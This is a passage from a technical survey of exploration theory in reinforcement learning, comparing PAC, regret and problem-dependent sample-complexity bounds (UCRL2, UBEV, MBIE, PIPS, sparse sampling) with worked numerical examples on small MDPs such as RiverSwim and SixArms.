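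The size of the effect follows from the simulator bound for L reward functions, which grows with the logarithm of L. If each state can have a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2^S reward functions, so log L is proportional to S and the bound grows from S·A to S²A.

To prove that no method avoids the factor, Jin and colleagues start with a single state whose A actions lead to many final states with nearly equal probabilities. The actions differ only in their slight deviations from equality, so the best action depends on where the rewards are. To do well for all reward functions, the learner must know nearly the whole pattern of deviations for each action, which takes on the order of S·A/ε² tries. Jin and colleagues then place about S such states at the ends of a branching tree. Any of these states could carry a large reward that a good policy must go there to collect, so the learner has to study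 them all.

This gives a lower bound of S²A/ε² episodes with scaled values. For the small example, the bound is 20,000 episodes, compared with 2,000 when the learner knows the reward in advance.

Their algorithm for this setting learns to reach each state in turn by treating it as the only state with a reward. As in Fiechter's setting, it can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. It then runs a random mixture of the policies it has found and builds a transition table from the data. R-max also works if it sets the reward in known states to 0, but its bound is much worse.

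The algorithm's bound has the right dependence on S, A and ε once ε is small enough. At ε = 0.1 it is of little use, because its second term, S⁴A·H⁶/ε with scaled values, comes to 2 × 10¹¹ episodes in the small example. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) replaces the separate runs for each state with a single run in which the artificial rewards keep changing. The learner can then reuse its data, which lowers the bound to S²A·H/ε² + S²A·H³/ε, or 2.2 million episodes.

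They also prove that the first of these terms is necessary if the transition probabilities can differ between steps of an episode. The learner then has to learn H tables instead of one, and the lower bound rises by a factor of H, to 200,000 episodes. Their proof settles a conjecture from 2024. When the probabilities are the same at every step, a 2021 algorithm that Ridel and Cohen cite already matches the lower bound of Jin and colleagues.

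The factor S² disappears again from the 1/ε² term if the learner knows in advance that the reward will come from a list of limited length, even if it doesn't know which entry. Ridel and Cohen prove a bound of S·A·H/ε² + S²A·H³/ε episodes for this case. In the small example the second term still dominates, so the list reduces the bound of 2.2 million episodes by less than a tenth. At ε = 0.0001 it reduces the bound from about 200 billion episodes to about 22 billion.

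## Repeated episodes, regret and uniform PAC bounds

Kakade's count ignores the size of each loss, whereas regret adds the losses up. If the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = (V* − V^π₁) + (V* − V^π₂) + … + (V* − V^π_K),

where V* is the best possible value from the starting state. With scaled values, each episode adds between 0 and 1.

Suppose two learners each play a million episodes, and ε = 0.1. One always follows a policy whose value is 0.05 below the optimum. The other earns nothing in 1,000 episodes and follows an optimal policy in the rest.

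| Learner | Episodes more than 0.1 below the best | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always slightly wrong | 0 | 50,000 |
| Rarely but badly wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slightly wrong learner has a perfect count but fifty times the regret. Which learner is better depends on the task. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of drug treatment, where regret alone can't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

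### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are good enough for a chosen ε. R-max, for example, never revises its estimates for a state-action pair after m tries. If its final policy earns 0.08 less per episode than the best policy, it meets a target of ε = 0.1, but its regret grows linearly, by 80,000 every million episodes.

A smaller ε reduces the later losses but prolongs exploration. Suppose the learner does badly in at most 20/ε² episodes, which is S·A/ε² in the small example. If it loses up to 1 in each of those episodes and up to ε in every other, its total loss over K episodes is at most about 20/ε² + εK. For a million episodes, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.034, which bounds the regret at about 51,000. In general, the best choice gives a bound that grows like K^(2/3). Regret of order √(SAK) would be about 4,500 here. Dann and colleagues prove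 that a PAC bound of order 1/ε² can't guarantee regret better than order K^(2/3).

Low regret doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes either. A learner that plays the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy otherwise, has a regret of at most √K after K episodes. That is 1,000 after a million episodes, but the learner never stops making the largest possible mistakes.

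Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can both keep its expected regret sublinear on every problem and make only finitely many mistakes for small ε. Their proof uses two slot machines. Suppose machine 1 pays out 60% of the time, machine 2 pays out 50% of the time, and the learner has some chance of giving up on machine 2 for good after N tries. If machine 2 instead paid out 70% of the time, any sequence of N results would be at least 0.6ᴺ times as likely as before. The learner would therefore still have some chance of giving up on machine 2, and it would then lose 0.1 in every later episode. To keep its expected regret sublinear, it must keep trying machine 2 forever. But if machine 2 is the worse one, each of those tries is a mistake, so the learner makes infinitely many.

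### UCRL2 and the diameter

For a learner with a single stream of experience and no discounting, regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned from the start and what the learner earned. The robot's fall from the ledge adds little to Kakade's count, but it adds to the regret on every later step. Since no learner can be sure to avoid such a fall, a useful regret bound has to assume that the environment has no pits.

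Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the diameter D, the average time the quickest policy takes between the two states farthest apart. On the hillside, the longest trip, from the bottom to the top, takes 3.3 steps on average, but with a pit the diameter is infinite.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP that fits the data, as does Lattimore and Hutter's later variant of UCRL. To find this MDP, it moves as much probability as the margin of error permits in each row of the estimated table from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It replans whenever the number of tries of some state-action pair has doubled since the last plan. In the small example, this happens at most about 570 times in a billion steps.

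With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)). Three estimates give this bound up to the constant and the logarithm.

1. In the learner's plan, the expected total rewards from two states differ by at most D. If the difference were larger, the learner could travel from the worse state to the better one in D steps on average and miss at most D in reward.
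2. After n tries of an action, the errors in its row add up to about √(S/n). A plan based on this row can therefore overestimate the reward by about D·√(S/n) each time the learner takes the action.
3. For a pair tried N times, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N. The total over all pairs is largest when the T steps are spread evenly, and is then about 2√(SAT). The regret is therefore on the order of D·√S·√(SAT) = D·S·√(AT).

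In the small example with D = 10, the average loss per step falls below 0.1 after D²S²A/ε² = 2 million steps. With the published constants and δ = 0.05, it takes about 130 billion steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret on the order of √(DSAT) on some MDP, which corresponds to 20,000 steps. In their hard MDP, the learner moves between states with reward and states without it, and leaving either kind takes about D/4 steps. One action in one of the unrewarded states gets the learner out slightly sooner, and the learner has to find it among the others. A wrong choice therefore loses reward for many steps, which is why the lower bound grows with D.

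Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, reduced the upper bound to √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of next states any action can have. This matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, if Γ is a small constant. If every state can follow every other, the upper bound gives 200,000 steps in the example.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* replaces the diameter with the span, which is never larger, and removes Γ from the leading term. For a learner that knows the span, the remaining gap is a factor of S in the start-up regret. The paper also proves that some start-up regret is unavoidable, since for any algorithm there is an MDP on which it loses at least 0.25 reward per step, on average, throughout the first DSA/32 steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1,000, this period lasts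 about 310,000 steps.

UCRL2 can fail if some state is unreachable. It assumes that the state gives the highest possible reward and that every action has a tiny chance of leading there, and no amount of data fully rules this out. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that the difficulty extends beyond UCRL2. In its example, if a certain transition has positive probability p, however small, the best average reward is 1 and the diameter is 1/p. If p is zero, the best average reward is 1/2 and the diameter is infinite. A learner that has never seen the transition can't tell which case it is in, so no efficient learner without prior knowledge can achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite.

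### Episodes of fixed length

If the environment restarts every H steps, a bad move can affect at most the rest of the episode, so the bounds don't need to depend on a diameter. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of software that tutors students for a yearly exam, where each student is an episode. The best policy depends on the time left, because a student who would benefit from spaced practice in the autumn may need intensive practice the day before the exam.

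Dann and Brunskill count the episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε below the best from the starting state. A poor choice near the end doesn't matter if the policy's value from the start is still within ε of the best. Their algorithm, UCFH, is an optimistic learner modelled on Lattimore and Hutter's variant of UCRL. It has at most on the order of S²A·H²/ε² such episodes, where ε is not scaled by the horizon H. Earlier bounds had at least one more factor of H. As in the simulator setting, the improvement comes from adding up the variances of the individual steps.

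Scaling turns the bound into S²A/ε² episodes, or 20,000 in the small example. Dann and Brunskill prove a lower bound of SA/ε², or 2,000 episodes. In their hard MDP, the learner starts each episode in one of many separate bandit problems, chosen at random, and its one decision there affects the reward for the rest of the episode. It needs to solve only enough of the bandits to do well on average, so the proof is harder than the one for Kakade's count. With their constants, the lower bound applies only to scaled accuracies finer than about 1/35,000.

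### One guarantee for every ε

An ordinary PAC guarantee holds for one ε, which the learner usually has to know in advance. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm uniform PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε > 0 at once, the number of episodes in which its policy is more than ε worse than the best is at most a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Such a learner is automatically PAC for every ε. Its policies converge to the best one, since for any ε only finitely many episodes lose more than ε. Dann and colleagues prove that its regret is also low by adding up the counts over all levels of accuracy. Sorting the episodes by loss, largest first, gives the same result. Suppose at most C/ε² episodes lose more than ε. If the k-th largest loss is g, then at least k episodes lose g or more, so k is at most C/g², and g is at most √(C/k). Summing this bound over K episodes gives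 a regret of at most 2√(CK). With C = 20 and a million episodes, the bound is about 8,900, compared with 51,000 for the learner tuned to a single ε.

This doesn't contradict the slot-machine theorem, which concerns expected regret. A uniform PAC learner may fail with probability δ and then lose reward forever, so its expected regret can still grow linearly.

The reverse conversion is weaker. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. That is true if the goal is to output a single good policy, because a learner with regret R after K episodes can pick one of its K policies at random, and the expected loss of that policy is R/K. But low regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes, as in the example of the learner with mistakes in episodes 1, 4, 9 and 16.

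A uniform PAC learner must keep using new data but eventually stop returning to bad actions. R-max stops using new data, and UCRL2 keeps returning to bad actions. The margin of error in UCRL2 is proportional to √(log(t)/n), where t is the total number of steps and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. If the learner stops trying an action, n stays the same while t grows, so the margin widens until the action looks promising again.

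The algorithm that Dann and colleagues propose, UBEV, uses a margin that depends only on n:

√((2·ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ))/n).

The term ln ln n widens the margin enough for it to hold for all n at once. A margin calculated for a single value of n would eventually fail if the learner checked it after every try. Giving the n-th check a failure probability proportional to δ/n² would fix this, but it adds a term of order ln n. Because an average changes little between n and 2n tries, it is enough to divide δ among the doublings of n. There are only about log₂ n doublings in n tries, so this adds a term of order ln ln n. In the small example with δ = 0.05, the numerator under the root rises from 11.2 to 17.2 over a billion tries, which makes the margin only 24% wider than it would be without the extra term.

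When ε is small, UBEV makes at most on the order of S·A·H⁴/ε² mistakes. Here ε is unscaled and transition probabilities may differ between the steps of an episode. The bound is a factor of H above the lower bound for that setting. In an experiment on random MDPs with up to 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than an algorithm that differed mainly in using the wider margins. The older PAC algorithms would not have changed their policies even once in 10 million episodes with five states. To make them learn, Dann and colleagues cut the waiting times by a factor of 1,000 for Delayed Q-learning and Mormax and by a factor of a million for UCFH. These cuts void the algorithms' guarantees.

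### The settled rate

By 2017, researchers had an algorithm, UCBVI, whose regret matched the lower bound after enough episodes. When transitions may change at each step and values are unscaled, the lower bound is the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, since no learner can lose more than H per episode. UCBVI matches this bound after S³AH³ episodes, or 2 million in the small example. Another algorithm, from 2020, matches it after S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes, or about 10³⁴ in the same example.

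Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this start-up requirement in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm matches the lower bound for every number of episodes, so it finds a policy within ε of the best after S·A·H³/ε² episodes for every ε.

The algorithm is a version of MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), from *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020). It estimates a model and adds a bonus to each action's value, with a larger bonus when the next state's value varies more. It updates a row of its table only when the number of tries for that row reaches a power of two, and then uses only the data from the most recent half of those tries.

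As in Kakade's analysis of R-max, the difficulty in the proof is that the learner's values depend on the same data as its estimates. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that the estimates are accurate for every possible history of updates. This works because each row changes at most log₂ K times, which limits the number of histories. The logarithm of that number is roughly S·A·H, the number of rows. Since the proof bounds the total error of all rows together, this adds only a logarithmic amount per row.

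However, the published bound multiplies SAH³K by log⁵(SAHK/δ) under the root. With this factor, in the small example with δ = 0.05, the bound improves on H·K only after about 5.5 billion episodes, even if the unstated constant is 1. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) removes the logarithms and matches the lower bound up to a constant, but only for expected regret and sufficiently large K.

### Why the powers of H differ

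Published lower bounds for these settings contain anything from one to three factors of H, mostly because of differences in what they measure.

| Setting | Published form | With scaled ε | Steps for S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted | S·A·H³/ε² samples | S·A·H/ε² samples | 20,000 |
| Single stream, discounted | S·A·H³/ε² steps | S·A·H/ε² steps | 20,000 |
| Single stream, average reward, D = 10 | S·A·D/ε² steps | S·A·D/ε² steps | 20,000 |
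| Episodes, same transitions at every step | S·A·H²/ε² episodes | S·A/ε² episodes | 20,000 |
| Episodes, transitions that change at each step | S·A·H³/ε² episodes | S·A·H/ε² episodes | 200,000 |

Unscaled values add a factor of H² to a bound that contains 1/ε², and H³ to one that contains 1/ε³. An episode has H steps, so a bound has one less factor of H when it counts episodes instead of steps. Transitions that can change at each step add a factor of H, as in reward-free exploration. With H = 10, a bound of S·A·H³/ε² = 20,000 therefore means 20,000 steps if it counts steps and 200,000 steps if it counts episodes.

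If the transitions stay the same from step to step, every setting in the table requires about S·A·H/ε² steps, with D in place of H for average reward. Without a simulator, the known algorithms achieve this rate only for small enough ε.

### Bounds without a horizon

The scaled rate S·A/ε² doesn't depend on H when measured in episodes rather than steps. Longer episodes require more decisions, but they also provide more data. When H = 1, the problem is a contextual bandit: the learner sees a state, picks one action, collects the reward and starts again. The best possible regret is then on the order of √(SAK). If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, can a learner match this regret when episodes last a million steps?

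The bound for the original version of MVP depends on H only through logarithms. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed H completely, so for fixed S, A, ε and δ, its algorithm needs a constant number of episodes, however long the episodes are. But its bound depends much more heavily on S, A and ε than earlier ones, and it isn't polynomial in S. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) made the running time polynomial by using policies that ignore the step number.

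*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* finally achieves a regret of √(SAK), up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, plus a start-up term of S⁸A³. Since the regret of an episode is at most 1, this term makes the bound trivial for the first 800 million episodes in the small example. The method that removed the start-up requirement for transitions that change at each step doesn't carry over directly. A learner with a single table combines data from different steps of an episode, so its estimates and values depend on each other in more complicated ways. It is still unknown whether the start-up term can be removed here too, or whether MDPs are harder than contextual bandits in short runs.

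## How far the worst-case bounds are from particular problems

The bounds so far hold for the hardest MDP of a given size, and most MDPs are much easier. Strehl and Littman tested four learners on RiverSwim and SixArms, the two small problems on which they had searched for R-max's best threshold. According to *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018), these are the traditional test problems for algorithms with guarantees.

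### RiverSwim and SixArms

In RiverSwim, a stroke upstream succeeds 30% of the time, and in the middle of the river it moves the swimmer backwards 10% of the time. Over 5,000 steps, a learner that settles for drifting earns 5 per step, or 25,000 in total. One that always swims upstream earns about 3.3 million, because each successful stroke in the top state earns 10,000.

In SixArms, the levers' chances of opening their rooms range from 100% down to 1%, and the rewards in the rooms range from 50 up to 6,000 per step. A learner that knew these values would need about 100 pulls to get into the best room and would then earn 6,000 on each remaining step, for a total of about 29 million.

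Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, list the average rewards of the four learners over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps and add their own algorithm, the optimistic initial model (OIM).

| Learner | RiverSwim, millions | SixArms, millions |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | 3.02 | 1.62 |
| R-max | 3.01 | 2.82 |
| Interval estimation (MBIE) | 3.17 | 9.21 |
| Interval estimation with a bonus (MBIE-EB) | 3.09 | 9.49 |
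| OIM | 3.20 | 10.01 |
| Best plan known in advance | 3.3 | 29 |

On RiverSwim, every learner earned at least 90% of the maximum. R-max fell short of the maximum by about 300,000, which is what the best plan earns in about 480 steps.

On SixArms, R-max did best with a threshold of six tries per state-action pair. The lever that succeeds 1% of the time has a 94% chance of failing on all six tries, in which case R-max never pulls it again. The learner needs about 300 pulls to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A threshold of 300 for all 42 state-action pairs would take 12,600 steps, more than twice the length of the run.

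Strehl and Littman describe the interval estimation learners' behavior on SixArms as near optimal, but the learners averaged only a third of 29 million. The reported margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 9 million across single runs, so some runs must have found the best room and many did not.

Strehl and Littman had shown earlier that a model-based learner with ε-greedy exploration fails to learn quickly on either problem. Szita and Lőrincz also tested ε-greedy in a 50-by-50 maze with a large reward in one corner and smaller ones in two others. It found the large reward in none of 20 runs with 20% random actions, and in four with 40%. OIM found it in every run and learned a policy worth 95% of the best in about 19,000 steps, fewer than three per state-action pair.

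### Model-based interval estimation

Strehl and Littman propose model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which, unlike R-max, uses the data from every try of a state-action pair. For each pair, it keeps the average reward, the observed frequencies of the next states, and a margin of error around each. It then plans with the most favourable MDP within those margins, as UCRL2 does.

On the hillside from the first section, three straight falls from the middle could make a learner give up on climbing. With three states and a failure probability of 1% for this row of transition probabilities, MBIE allows the errors in the row to add up to √(12.8/n) after n tries, and it can move half of that margin to the best next state. After three falls, half the margin is more than 1, so MBIE still plans with a success rate of 100%. After 100 falls, the rate would be 18%. Climbing is worthwhile above 6%, so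 the learner would give up only after about 900 straight falls.

The simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the estimated model and adds a bonus of β/√n to the reward of an action it has tried n times. Strehl and Littman prove that both algorithms are PAC-MDP, with the same bound as R-max up to logarithmic factors.

OIM gets a similar effect by starting with a model in which each action has already led once to an imaginary state with a very high reward. After n real tries of an action, this imaginary visit has a weight of 1/(n+1) in the model.

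### The bound for RiverSwim and the price of tuning

RiverSwim has S = 6, A = 2 and, with γ = 0.95, H = 20. We divide the rewards by 10,000 to scale the values. Even from the top state, the best policy is then worth only 0.084, because the swimmer earns the large reward on few steps. At ε = 0.1, therefore, no learner can take a step that counts as suboptimal. The guarantee starts to constrain the learner only when ε is below about 0.04, so 0.01 is a more suitable target.

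| Steps | Formula | RiverSwim, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, R-max | S²A·H³/ε³ | 576 billion |
| Upper bound, EUBRL | S·A·H/ε² + S²A·H/ε | 2.5 million |
| Lower bound for the hardest MDPs | S·A·H/ε² | 2.4 million |
| Length of the experiment | | 5,000 |

A better algorithm or a tighter proof could remove most of the gap between the first two rows, but no worst-case bound can get below the third. The rest of the difference is due to RiverSwim itself. In its lowest state, swimming upstream is the better choice as long as it succeeds more than about once in a thousand tries. The true rate is 30%, so a few tries are enough to identify the better action. The bounds must also hold for MDPs in which the two actions are nearly equal in value and a small estimation error reverses the choice.

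The learners did well because Strehl and Littman tried a range of settings and reported the best. For R-max on RiverSwim, the best threshold was 16 tries, whereas the formula S·H²/ε² gives 24 million for ε = 0.01. Solving the formula for ε with 16 tries gives ε = 12, which guarantees nothing when values lie between 0 and 1. The setting works because a stroke that succeeds 30% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of failing 16 times in a row, but the learner can't know that in advance.

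The interval methods were also run with parameter values far from those their theorems require. The proof for MBIE-EB requires a β of nearly 70 times the largest reward, so the bonus alone would exceed that reward for the first 4,600 tries of each action. The tuned β was 0.4 times the largest reward. For MBIE on RiverSwim, the best margin for the transition probabilities was zero, so all the optimism came from the rewards. OIM's theorem requires a reward in paradise more than a million times the largest real reward, but the tuned value was a fifth of the largest real reward.

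The results also leave out the experience used for tuning. Someone who tries ten settings for 1,000 runs each, at 5,000 steps per run, has used 50 million steps, but the best learner then appears to master the problem in 5,000. A learner with a single stream of experience can't be tuned this way.

### Do these algorithms explore too much?

*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, by Kenji Kawaguchi, argues that PAC-MDP algorithms explore for so long that some learners may not get near the optimum in their lifetimes. Kawaguchi also criticizes papers that propose these algorithms for rarely including experiments, or for tuning the parameters until the guarantee no longer holds.

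Kawaguchi's weaker requirement replaces the best possible value with the value of the best plan under the most accurate model the learner could reach with h more samples of each action. The matching algorithm plans as if the next h tries of every action would all lead to the best state. With h = 8, this optimism has a weight of 8/(n+8) after n tries, which falls to 10% after 72 tries. MBIE, with the margins its theorem requires, needs about 1,400 tries on RiverSwim to reach 10%.

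Kawaguchi's algorithm earned more than the algorithms it was compared with in a test on a chain of five states, where a small reward encourages the learner to stay at the start. MBIE did reasonably well only when its accuracy parameter was so loose that its guarantee was meaningless. But Kawaguchi's guarantee also weakens when h is small, since the best model reachable with eight samples can be quite wrong.

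Theorists can reply that the bounds are meant to show which principles of exploration are sound, not to predict running times. Strehl and Littman present their theorem this way, as a formal validation of a method that already learned efficiently in tests. Experiments partly support this view. ε-greedy exploration, which can take exponentially long in theory, also fails in practice, while the methods with polynomial bounds still work when their constants are reduced.

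The bounds are much less useful for choosing among sound methods. MBIE's bound is slightly worse than R-max's, but MBIE earned three times as much reward on SixArms. Delayed Q-learning's bound had the best dependence on S when Strehl and Littman wrote, but they report that both versions of MBIE greatly outperform it in practice.

Newer experiments by Ma and Lee fit the same pattern. They tested EUBRL, whose bound nearly matches the lower bound, on Kawaguchi's five-state chain in 500 runs of 1,000 steps. Its average total reward was 3,473, compared with 3,462 for MBIE-EB, 3,158 for PSRL (which plans with an MDP drawn at random from its beliefs) and 3,090 for R-max. The lead over MBIE-EB is smaller than EUBRL's standard error of 16. A learner that planned with its average beliefs and got no reward for exploring earned 3,078. On another problem, with two loops, that learner earned 233, compared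 with 395 for EUBRL.

The differences grow with the size of the problem. DeepSea is an N-by-N grid with its reward in the far corner, so random actions almost never reach it, as in the combination lock. In a version with random transitions and distracting rewards, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in all 20 runs at every size tested. On the larger grids without randomness, PSRL fell behind. Ma and Lee suggest that it keeps switching between sampled models and so explores more than necessary.

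EUBRL's experiments also go beyond its theory. Ma and Lee used a reward prior that adapts to how much the rewards vary, even though they prove that with such a prior the estimates can fail to be optimistic enough on some MDPs. They chose it because it adjusted more smoothly to their varied test problems.

### Bounds that depend on the problem

Strehl and Littman thought a formal account of MBIE's advantage would need bounds that depend on the particular MDP. They pointed to multi-armed bandits, where an algorithm that drops an action as soon as it is clearly worse needs far fewer tries than one that samples all actions equally often.

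In a particular problem, the number of tries needed depends on the gap Δ between the value of the best action and the value of each other action. Telling two actions apart takes about 1/Δ² tries. If ten actions all trail the best one by 0.2, ruling them out takes about 250 tries, even if the required accuracy is 0.01. The worst-case rate of 1/ε² per action gives 100,000, because in the worst case every gap is about as small as ε.

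In an MDP the learner also has to get to the state. If a policy tries some action in a given state in a fraction w of its episodes, 1/Δ² tries take 1/(w·Δ²) episodes. No policy can visit every state often, so the learner has to spread its visits in a way that suits the most expensive pair. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2022), in *Beyond No Regret*, combine these costs in a measure they call gap-visitation complexity. Its main part is

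Σ_h min_π max_{s,a} 1/(w_h^π(s,a)·Δ_h(s,a)²),

where w_h^π(s,a) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h of an episode.

Two further rules keep the measure from growing too large. If no policy reaches a state in more than 1% of episodes, the learner can tolerate an error there 100 times larger, because it affects few episodes. For ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of episodes needed for such a state from a million to 100. The measure also adds a separate H²/ε² for each action that is nearly as good as the best. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the total never exceeds the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

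### An example with two rooms

Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate the measure with a three-state MDP, to which we add numbers here. The learner starts each episode in front of two doors. The good door leads to a green room 99% of the time and to a red room otherwise, and the bad door always leads to the red room. Each room has two buttons, and pressing either one ends the episode. The green room's buttons give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and the red room's give 0.5 and 0.3.

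Under the best plan, the learner takes the good door and presses the better button in whichever room it enters. Pressing the wrong button in the red room loses 0.2, but the learner gets there only once in 100 episodes, so a plan with that mistake loses 0.002 per episode on average. To be sure of finding the exact best plan, a learner that relies on a worst-case bound needs an unscaled ε below 0.002.

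| Count | Calculation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | S·A·H³/ε² = 3 × 2 × 8/0.002² | 12,000,000 |
| Always using the good door | 1/(0.005 × 0.2²) | 5,000 |
| Using each door half the time | 1/(0.25 × 0.2²) + 1/(0.5 × 0.4²) | 113 |

A learner that always uses the good door presses each red button in 0.5% of episodes. One that splits its visits evenly between the rooms presses each of the four buttons in 25% of episodes. The last row also includes the samples needed to tell the doors apart, whose values differ by about 0.4.

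Any learner with low regret behaves much like the one in the second row, since it has to avoid the bad door. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such learners can need arbitrarily many times more episodes to identify the best policy, because the chance of entering the red room through the good door can be as small as we like. Their algorithm, Moca, learns how to reach the states it still needs data from, samples their actions, and eliminates the clearly worse ones, all without relying on optimism.

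The detour through the bad door is worthwhile only if rewards during training don't matter and the accuracy target is very strict. With ε = 0.01, the learner could ignore the red room entirely.

### The least a learner can do on a given MDP

Gaps alone don't explain why RiverSwim is easy. In its lowest state, the scaled value of swimming upstream exceeds that of drifting by a gap Δ of only 0.0015, so 1/Δ² is more than 400,000 tries. But a few tries are enough, because the result of a single stroke changes the swimmer's future value only slightly, so there is little noise to average out.

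Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, use a measure that takes this into account. It compares the real MDP with every alternative that has a different best policy. Each episode provides a certain amount of evidence against an alternative, namely the expected logarithm of how much more likely the data are under the real MDP. The learner picks an exploration policy to collect evidence as fast as possible, and an imaginary opponent picks the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If Γ is the evidence per episode when both choose as well as they can, any learner that finds the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

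ln(1/(2.4δ))/Γ

episodes.

In the example with two rooms, suppose the rewards have a variance of 1, as Kone and Jamieson assume. The hardest alternative to rule out is one in which a room's two buttons have the same average reward, or the worse button is slightly better. If the learner tries a room's buttons equally often, each visit provides evidence of 0.2²/8 = 0.005. With visits split evenly between the rooms, Γ is 0.0025, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is about 850 episodes. A learner that always uses the good door gets only 0.00005 of evidence per episode about the red room and needs about 42,000 episodes.

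In those 850 episodes, the learner that explores evenly uses the bad door about 420 times and loses about 170 in reward. The other learner loses only about 85 from pressing the wrong red button, even if it does so throughout its 42,000 episodes. So the slower learner is the better choice when the rewards earned during learning matter.

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS, approaches the lower bound without being given the MDP. It keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs and updates it after every episode.

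1. It computes the best policy for the MDP it has estimated from the data.
2. It draws MDPs at random from a widened version of the distribution until it finds one in which that policy isn't the best. This is the challenger.
3. It adjusts its exploration policy to visit the places where the challenger and the estimate differ most. Occasionally it explores a random state-action pair instead, in case the early estimates are misleading.
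4. If a large number of draws produces no challenger, it stops and returns the policy.

The computation per episode grows like S²A·H, about the same as for planning once with the estimated model. Earlier methods with bounds for particular problems often had to list every policy. The small example has 2¹⁰⁰ policies when the choice can differ at each of the 10 steps.

Against three learners that use optimism or random sampling, PIPS had its clearest advantage on a larger version of the two-room example, where optimistic learners reach some states with a probability that shrinks exponentially with S. The other tests were an eight-state RiverSwim and a combination lock, where following the most promising policy already leads to the states that matter.

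Kone and Jamieson prove that PIPS matches the lower bound, including the constant, as δ goes to zero. The theorem assumes a single best policy and gives no threshold for how small δ must be, so it can't be used to calculate how many episodes are needed at δ = 0.05. Bounds that hold at ordinary confidence levels, such as Moca's, have additional terms that can be larger than the main one. Most of the earlier bounds are for finding a policy within some ε > 0 of the best, and an optimal method for that is still an open problem.

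## Problems with too many states to visit

A bound that grows with S·A is useless if the learner can visit only a tiny fraction of the states. For example, language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state can be the text so far, and the action the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens, far too many for a learner to try each one.

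People nevertheless train language models with reinforcement learning, so these training problems must have some property that the hardest MDPs of the same size lack. Theorists have proposed several assumptions that could let an algorithm learn without visiting every state.

### Planning for one state at a time

In a very large MDP, writing down a policy is impossible because it has one entry per state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by computing an action only for the learner's current state. They assume that the learner has a simulator.

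Their algorithm calls the simulator C times for each action in the current state, then C times for each action in every state this produces, and so on down to a fixed depth. With two actions and C = 3, the first level has 6 states, the second 36 and the third 216. The algorithm gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up, averaging over the sampled outcomes of each action and keeping the highest average. The learner takes the action with the highest estimated value in the current state, then builds a new tree from the next state.

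The tree may contain almost none of the states the learner could reach. The method still works because, as with the simulator methods described earlier, the learner needs accurate averages rather than accurate transition probabilities. All the averages in the tree have to be accurate at once, but the chance that a given average is inaccurate shrinks exponentially with C, so C only has to grow roughly in proportion to the depth.

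The number of simulator calls doesn't depend on S, but it is on the order of (A·C) raised to the power of the depth. For γ = 0.9, A = 2 and a scaled ε of 0.1, the formulas in the theorem give a depth of 79 and a C of about 55 billion, so choosing a single action takes about 10⁸⁷² calls. Kearns and colleagues show that sampling less at the deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the number to about its square root. In practice, someone would use a much smaller tree and give up the theorem's guarantee. A tree with C = 20 and a depth of 3 takes about 66,000 calls.

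No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. The proof uses a tree of states with two actions in each and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. If the learner can stay at that leaf and collect 1 on every step, a leaf 21 steps away has a value of 0.109 at the root, so a learner with ε = 0.1 has to find it. The tree has about 2 million leaves, and the other states contain no information about which one has the reward, so the search takes about a million calls on average.

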